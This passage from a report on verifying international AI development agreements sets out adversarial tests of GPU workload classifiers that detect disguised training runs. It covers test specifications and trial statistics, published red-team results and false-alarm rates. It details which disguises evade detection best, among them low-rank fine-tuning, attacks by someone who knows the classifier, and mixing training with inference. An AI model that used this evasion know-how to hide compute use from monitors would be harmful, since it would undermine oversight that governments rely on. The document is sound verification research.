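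Worst-case design can make any verification look hopeless, because a critic can always imagine a cleverer adversary. Opponents of a test ban did this by arguing that a country could hide nuclear tests in underground cavities. The specification therefore fixes in advance what the red team may do and the largest penalty. The test then covers the worst case within limits that both governments have accepted, and anyone who wants a harsher test has to argue for changing a particular entry in the specification.

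### Testing with unfamiliar disguises

Held-out strategy tests, which leave out one kind of disguise at a time, estimate how well a classifier would perform against a disguise its developers did not anticipate.

Testing against fixed sets of known attacks has made machine-learning defences look stronger than they were. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, always detected the disguises it had trained on but did much worse on some of the kinds they left out of its training.

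Testers should hold both a disguise and a model out of the classifier's training data at the same time, because a real operator could use a new disguise on a new model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* holds out only one at a time. When it holds out a disguise, the training data still include other recordings of the same models, and when it holds out a model, they still include the disguise.

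Developers can also learn from a held-out disguise without adding it to the training data. In the same study, the researchers designed an extra detection rule for the disguise that was hardest for their classifier to detect. The rule works well, but its results don't measure performance on an unfamiliar disguise, because the researchers had studied that disguise before writing the rule. They also chose the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their existing honest recordings. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and checked it on others, the rule did add false alarms. Testers should therefore keep three separate sets of recordings for training, setting thresholds and the final test.

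*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at four American national laboratories, describes a similar problem in software for monitoring nuclear proliferation. The researchers explain that setting aside a random part of the available data for testing, the usual method, works poorly when violations are rare and the data are biased. When developers repeatedly evaluate their software on the same test data, information about those data also leaks into the design and inflates the scores.

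Repeated attempts raise a classifier's chance of passing by luck, even without a leak. A classifier with a true detection probability of 90 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing a 29-trial test, but a 21 per cent chance of passing at least one of five such tests. Testers should limit the number of attempts and use new recordings for each.

A classifier can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Anderson and colleagues describe a model that analysed images of signals and appeared to concentrate on vertical stripes, as experts expected, but had identified the images as curtains. Testers should record honest work and disguised training on the same machines, because a classifier might learn to recognise the machine if all the honest work came from one and all the disguised training from another.

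### A pass mark for each class

A classifier should pass only if it meets the target in every class that the agreement relies on it to cover. Rahman and Tajdari's held-out tests averaged about 92 per cent over 20 kinds of disguise, which would meet a 90 per cent target, but five of the 20 were below 90 per cent.

The targets can differ by class, for example 90 per cent for an undeclared run and 50 per cent for a declared run that slightly exceeds the limit. If the classifier misses the target for a class, inspectors would have to cover that class with another measure.

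If a classifier's detection probability is below the target in even one class, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that class, so requiring a pass in every class limits its chance of passing overall to at most 5 per cent. The risk is that a good classifier will fail. One that detects 99 per cent of runs in every class has a 75 per cent chance of completing 29 trials in one class without a miss, but only about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in all 15 classes.

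Testers can solve this by running more trials and allowing a few misses. Each row of the table still shows at least 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence.

| Misses allowed | Trials per class | Chance that a 99 per cent classifier passes one class | Chance that it passes all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 75% | 1% |
| 1 | 46 | 92% | 30% |
| 2 | 61 | 98% | 70% |
| 4 | 89 | 99.8% | 97% |

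Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of misses allowed before they start. If they plan 29 trials with no misses allowed, then add 17 more after a single miss, the chance of passing a classifier that detects only 90 per cent of runs rises from 5 to 7 per cent.

### A specification for a slow run

In this example, the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s has declared it for inference only but uses 100 of the chips, or 1 per cent, for a protracted forbidden run. A meter for the whole site would be a poor choice of sensor for a run this small relative to the site, so the specification requires readings from each chip.

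| Entry | Specification |
|---|---|
| Route and class | Disguised work at one site; protracted, wholly altered |
| Technical objective | Detect undeclared training on monitored chips |
| Violation and amount | Training a new model with 10^24 FLOP on 100 H100s, which takes 289 days without a disguise |
| Deadline | Alarm by day 138, a week before the halfway point |
| Readings | Nine protected counters on every chip, read once a second; a gap of more than 11 hours counts as an alarm |
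| Knowledge | The classifier's design, settings and alarm threshold |
| Freedom | The red team may change the training software, the schedule and the other work on the chips, but not the sensors |
| Largest throughput penalty | 60 per cent, including any extra computation needed to produce an equally good model |
| Detection probability | At least 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
| False alarm probability | At most 1 per cent per site in 138 days, for all classes together |
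| Broad test | 61 runs with different models, using models and kinds of disguise that are absent from the training data; at most two misses |
| Worst-case test | 61 new runs of the combination that the classifier detects least often; at most two misses |
| Further attempts | Only with new models, disguises and recordings |

The 11-hour limit on gaps comes from the abrupt case, because the same site could switch all its chips to training.

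Testers cannot run these trials at full length. Sixty-one runs on 100 chips for 138 days would take about 840,000 chip-days, or 29 times as much computation as the violation. Each run would use nearly 5×10^23 FLOP, enough to require approval under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

One-day trials are more practical. The two tests would then take 12,200 chip-days, about 40 per cent of the forbidden run, and each trial would use 3.5×10^21 FLOP, which the draft permits without approval. Any run that did not raise the alarm within the day would count as a miss. This is stricter than the deadline requires, because evidence that grows slowly might still be enough to raise the alarm by day 138.

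The recordings should begin at random points in the training, because some of the signs that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses come from changes in memory during the first 30 seconds, and a real run starts only once. The red team would also have to keep the disguise unchanged during a trial, so testers would need a separate case for an operator who switches disguises during the run.

False alarms would be harder to test because there is no similar shortcut for a limit that covers 138 days. Testers would need 299 honest periods of that length without an alarm. A hundred sites could supply them in about 14 months, although successive periods at the same site would not be fully independent. If 59 sites each completed a first period without an alarm, that would show a false alarm probability of at most 5 per cent. Inspectors could start with that figure and lower it as more periods passed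 without an alarm, but they would have to keep checking it because the permitted work at the sites would change.

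## What published adversarial tests have shown

No published test yet meets the specification for a slow run, which calls for 61 disguised runs with different models and a day of readings from each. Two studies from 2026 come closest, one using counters inside the chip and the other using a sensor outside it. Both found high detection rates against most disguises, but neither included enough models or honest workloads to show how a classifier would perform at a site with thousands of chips.

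### Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, reading nine counters once a second. The hardware ranged from a laptop chip to data-centre machines with eight GPUs. Of the runs, 867 were training, 421 of them disguised. The rest were inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle time. The average run lasted just under three minutes.

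The table shows how detection changed over their five rounds of attack and defence.

| Round | Kind of disguise introduced | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection by the improved classifier, with the disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing processor use | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
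| 4 | Combinations on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several GPUs | 71–100% | Over 99% |
| 5 | Attacks by someone who knows the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate over the whole collection, which includes undisguised work and disguises that the classifier could have learned from other runs. The held-out results are a better guide to how it would perform against a state that invents its own disguise. They average 95.2 per cent over the 18 families of disguise designed without knowledge of the classifier's internal workings, and 92.2 per cent over all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp later mistakenly cited 98.2 per cent as the held-out average.

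Detection was below 90 per cent for five families. Two change processor use (59 and 80 per cent) and one mixes training with inference (87 per cent). The other two are the attacks from round 5 (87 and 43 per cent).

Even 43 per cent may be too favourable. The attackers had studied the round 4 classifier, but Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on other round 5 attacks before measuring that figure. Against the version the attackers had studied, detection fell as low as 6 per cent. The lower figure is closer to the conditions of a slow run, whose specification lets the red team know the design, settings and threshold of the classifier under test. The forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* also treats this knowledge as the normal case, and suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping the timing of measurements secret.

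### A sensor outside the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of honest work, using 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models not in its training data.

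They then recorded four kinds of disguised training ten times each on all 17 models, which gave 680 more recordings. They also measured the throughput penalty on four of the models.

| Kind of disguise | Detection after training on honest work only | Detection after training on the other three disguises | Throughput penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
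| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing a light form of fine-tuning with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models, so results for individual models may fall outside them.

Gargiulo and Kulp wrote an extra rule for the last disguise, which raised the detection rate for that disguise to at least 98 per cent. They had studied the disguise before writing the rule, so the fair estimate for an unfamiliar one is still 48 to 88 per cent. They did not test a disguise designed to defeat the rule.

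A slower sensor may be enough. Cutting the sampling rate from about ten million to 38,000 readings a second lowered accuracy on undisguised workloads only from 97 to 95 per cent. At two bytes per reading, storage would fall from 1.7 terabytes to about 7 gigabytes per chip per day. The paper does not report whether the slower readings still reveal disguised training.

### What disguises cost

The throughput penalties give inspectors more time. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s normally takes 29 days. If the penalties measured on one H200 also applied to this run, the first three disguises in the table would lengthen it to 40 to 66 days. The halfway point would move from day 14 to between day 20 and day 33.

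Kimpson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated the power use of a whole data centre and tried eight kinds of disguise across 46 settings. Their detector caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. Two of the three exceptions varied the timing of the training. Based on measurements on a real A100, they would reduce training speed by 61 and 79 per cent respectively, but they hid only 24 and 12 per cent of windows. The third exception hid 55 per cent without slowing the training, but made the model learn less from each unit of computation.

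Some disguises also raise power use elsewhere in the computer, which an inspector could notice by comparing the GPU's own power readings with those of a plug-in meter. Rahman and Tajdari made this comparison on a desktop machine. The rest of the machine used 68 to 80 watts during undisguised AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with four kinds of disguise, because the main processor was running heavily to disguise the GPU's activity.

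Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguising the largest training runs would be prohibitively inefficient, but they did not publish how much each disguise slowed training. The slowdowns that Gargiulo and Kulp measured do not support so strong a conclusion, because a government that wants a forbidden model might well accept a run of 66 days instead of 29.

### What the hardest disguise could achieve

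In both studies, the hardest disguise to detect used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It leaves a fainter trace than ordinary training because it updates fewer weights. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the method also limits what the model can learn.

An operator could use this method to improve an existing model, but it is poorly suited to pretraining a new one. It therefore belongs mainly to the route for further training of existing models, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits to 10^23 FLOP. A poor result for this disguise is weak evidence about whether a classifier would detect a pretraining run of 10^24 FLOP.

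Pretraining on that scale needs many chips, so the tests with several GPUs are more relevant. Rahman and Tajdari detected more than 99 per cent of this training, even when the classifier had not been trained on the disguise. They attribute the result partly to the traffic between GPUs, which the operator also has to disguise. But all four of these families date from round 4, before the attackers knew how the classifier worked. Nobody has shown how well the classifier would do against an informed attacker with several GPUs.

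The same disguise can therefore be a minor problem on one acquisition path and a serious one on another. An average over all 20 families does not show this difference.

### Comparing chips with their declared work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that classifying workloads from outside measurements would probably be difficult against a state. It said the task might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because they could then collect correctly labelled examples on the chips they would later monitor.

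Kimpson tested a related approach on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work: reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In about 13 hours of test recordings, all made on one day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

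However, Kimpson used a single model with 168 million weights and did not test the low-rank disguise that was hardest to detect in the other two studies. One disguised run scored only slightly above the alarm threshold, and an operator who adjusted that run's disguise to the detector might get below the threshold.

### Which routes the tests cover

All the detection rates above are for one route, disguised work at a single site, which accounts for five of the 15 possible classes in the grid. None of the tests examined the six classes in which work is split among sites or the four in which permitted training provides cover.

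The tests also leave gaps within the five classes. The recordings of real chips are too short to show whether evidence would accumulate over a three-day run or a 289-day one. Only Kimpson and colleagues followed runs for a whole day, and those runs were simulated.

Researchers have done little testing of runs that use a small share of the chips' time. One of Rahman and Tajdari's families includes cases in which a GPU trains for only about 5 per cent of the time. The classifier's average detection rate across the family's 11 variants is 97.6 per cent, but this does not show how often it detected the most diluted one. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main training run to 20 per cent of the AI power use at their simulated site and still detected it every time. The slow run in the specification uses 1 per cent of the site's chips, far below anything they tried.

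Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, analysed how a customer might split a training run among cloud companies and concluded that detection is probably feasible and practical. Rahman and Tajdari note, however, that such detection depends on each company recognising the training on its own chips. If a disguise defeats the classifier at every company, combining the companies' results will not reveal the run. A state that owns all the sites also poses a different problem from a customer who rents them, because a cloud company has no reason to help its customer cheat.

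Checking network traffic might help with split work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a timestamped code for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The proposal is a schematic design, so it has no detection rate to compare with the classifiers' rates.

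The closest work on using permitted training as cover is *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, which tests whether power readings can confirm that a chip is training a language model. A detector trained only on data from Llama training runs classified Qwen training as similar, and distinguished both from inference and from the training of an image model. Inspectors could use such a detector to check what kind of training an operator is doing, but not whether the operator has continued past the agreed limit. The study did not include disguised work.

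### Whether there are enough trials

Gargiulo and Kulp used only 17 models, too few to support a claim of 90 per cent detection for any one disguise. Supporting that claim at 95 per cent confidence takes 29 independent runs without a miss.

The independent trials in Rahman and Tajdari's study are harder to count. Half of their 20 families have a single variant, and the largest has 11. If each variant counts as one trial, a perfect result for the largest family supports a claim of 76 per cent. If each run counts instead, the average family has 21 trials, and a perfect result would support a claim of 87 per cent at best.

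Pooling the families would provide enough trials for a broad test of disguised work, but the classifier would probably fail it. If it detected 92.2 per cent of runs, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of missing no more than two in 61 trials. It would have practically no chance of passing the worst-case test if it detected only 43 per cent of runs with the hardest disguise.

Kimpson's 188 episodes all involve the same small model and the same kind of disguise. They show that the detector works reliably in that case, but not how well it would work with other models.

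The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues do have enough trials. The detector flagged all 200 simulated runs of one of their two strongest disguises within six hours, which supports a claim of at least 98 per cent detection. It flagged 87 per cent of runs using the other disguise after a day, which is below the target. These results apply to real data centres only if the simulation is realistic. Its model of training uses published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real power readings.

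### False alarms at a large site

Rahman and Tajdari give a false alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, but do not make clear whether this is a share of runs or of 30-second windows. The main text refers to runs, and a footnote to windows. Their other figures suggest windows, because the published precision (the share of alarms that were correct) implies that training made up about 54 per cent of the items classified, whereas it made up 62 per cent of the runs.

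At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent per window, a site with 10,000 GPUs doing honest work would produce about 306 false alarms every 30 seconds, or 880,000 a day. If the rate applied to runs instead, and each GPU did one run a day, inspectors would still have 306 false alarms to investigate daily. The specification allows the whole site a 1 per cent chance of even one false alarm in 138 days.

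Inspectors could, however, count flags over an hour instead of responding to each one. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. On average, the classifier would flag about four of them on an honest operator's GPU and 51 on a GPU running the held-out disguise that was hardest to detect. If errors occurred at random, inspectors who waited for 25 flags in an hour before responding would catch nearly all the disguised training and almost never accuse an honest operator.

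Errors are unlikely to be that random, because a job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 inference set-ups on one GPU fell within the training range for arithmetic per unit of data moved from memory. Their classifier avoids many such errors by looking at changes over time. But they do not report whether the remaining false alarms are scattered or come from a few kinds of honest work, which determines whether waiting for more flags would help.

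Kimpson found a clear example of clustering. Kimpson trained two classifiers using Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and method, then applied them to new recordings of a different model. The classifier trained on both disguised and honest work caught all three disguised runs in this comparison, but it also flagged every window in which the GPU was processing prompts, an ordinary part of inference. The classifier trained only on honest work flagged 2.4 per cent of those windows and missed one disguised run completely.

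The comparison is not exact, because Kimpson used different recording equipment and reached 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97 per cent. The comparison still shows that training a classifier on disguises can make it unusable for a kind of honest work that the testers left out. Testers should therefore hold out kinds of honest work as well as kinds of disguise.

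Kimpson's own detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day. Most of those hours were idle time. The 28 minutes of answer generation produced no false alarms, but that is too short a period to show much, and Kimpson's 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate for that work is about six an hour. Honest work also changes from day to day. When Kimpson used a few minutes of answer generation from one day as the baseline, the detector flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

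A meter for the whole site has an advantage here because it produces one stream of alarms instead of 10,000. But it responds to any regular cycle in power use, so inspectors would also have to learn which cycles come from the site's power controls or from permitted work.

### Trusting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the counters. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for follow-up research, acknowledges that weaknesses in Nvidia's software and in the operating system could let an operator falsify them, and proposes using hardware sensors instead.

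An external probe removes that problem but requires access to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously. Kimpson also notes that a probe on the supply cables misses the power a GPU draws through the slot that connects it to the computer.

Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues tested a timing method that does not require inspectors to trust the chip or its host. An outside computer sends the GPU a calculation and times the reply. A slow reply suggests that the chip is busy with something else. The researchers tried calculations that test different parts of the GPU, including its memory and the circuits that multiply matrices. The results, which they describe as heuristic indicators rather than proof, could help inspectors account for chip time but do not distinguish training from inference.

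A further weakness of a detector that learns from declared work is that inspectors must record that work on the operator's own chips. If they forget to record a permitted activity, they will usually notice, because the detector will raise false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the GPU's idle time.

Training that takes place during the recordings used to set the alarm threshold is more dangerous because the detector may treat it as normal. In one test, training made up about 5 per cent of these recordings. The detector then missed one disguised run entirely and raised no extra alarms on honest work, so an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

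Kimpson recommends running known training on the chips from time to time to check that the detector flags it. Ordinary training is too easy to detect, since even the faulty detector flagged more than 99 per cent of it, so the check has to use training that closely resembles the declared work. Inspectors could take the hardest cases from the red team's worst-case test and keep running them at monitored sites after the classifier has passed.
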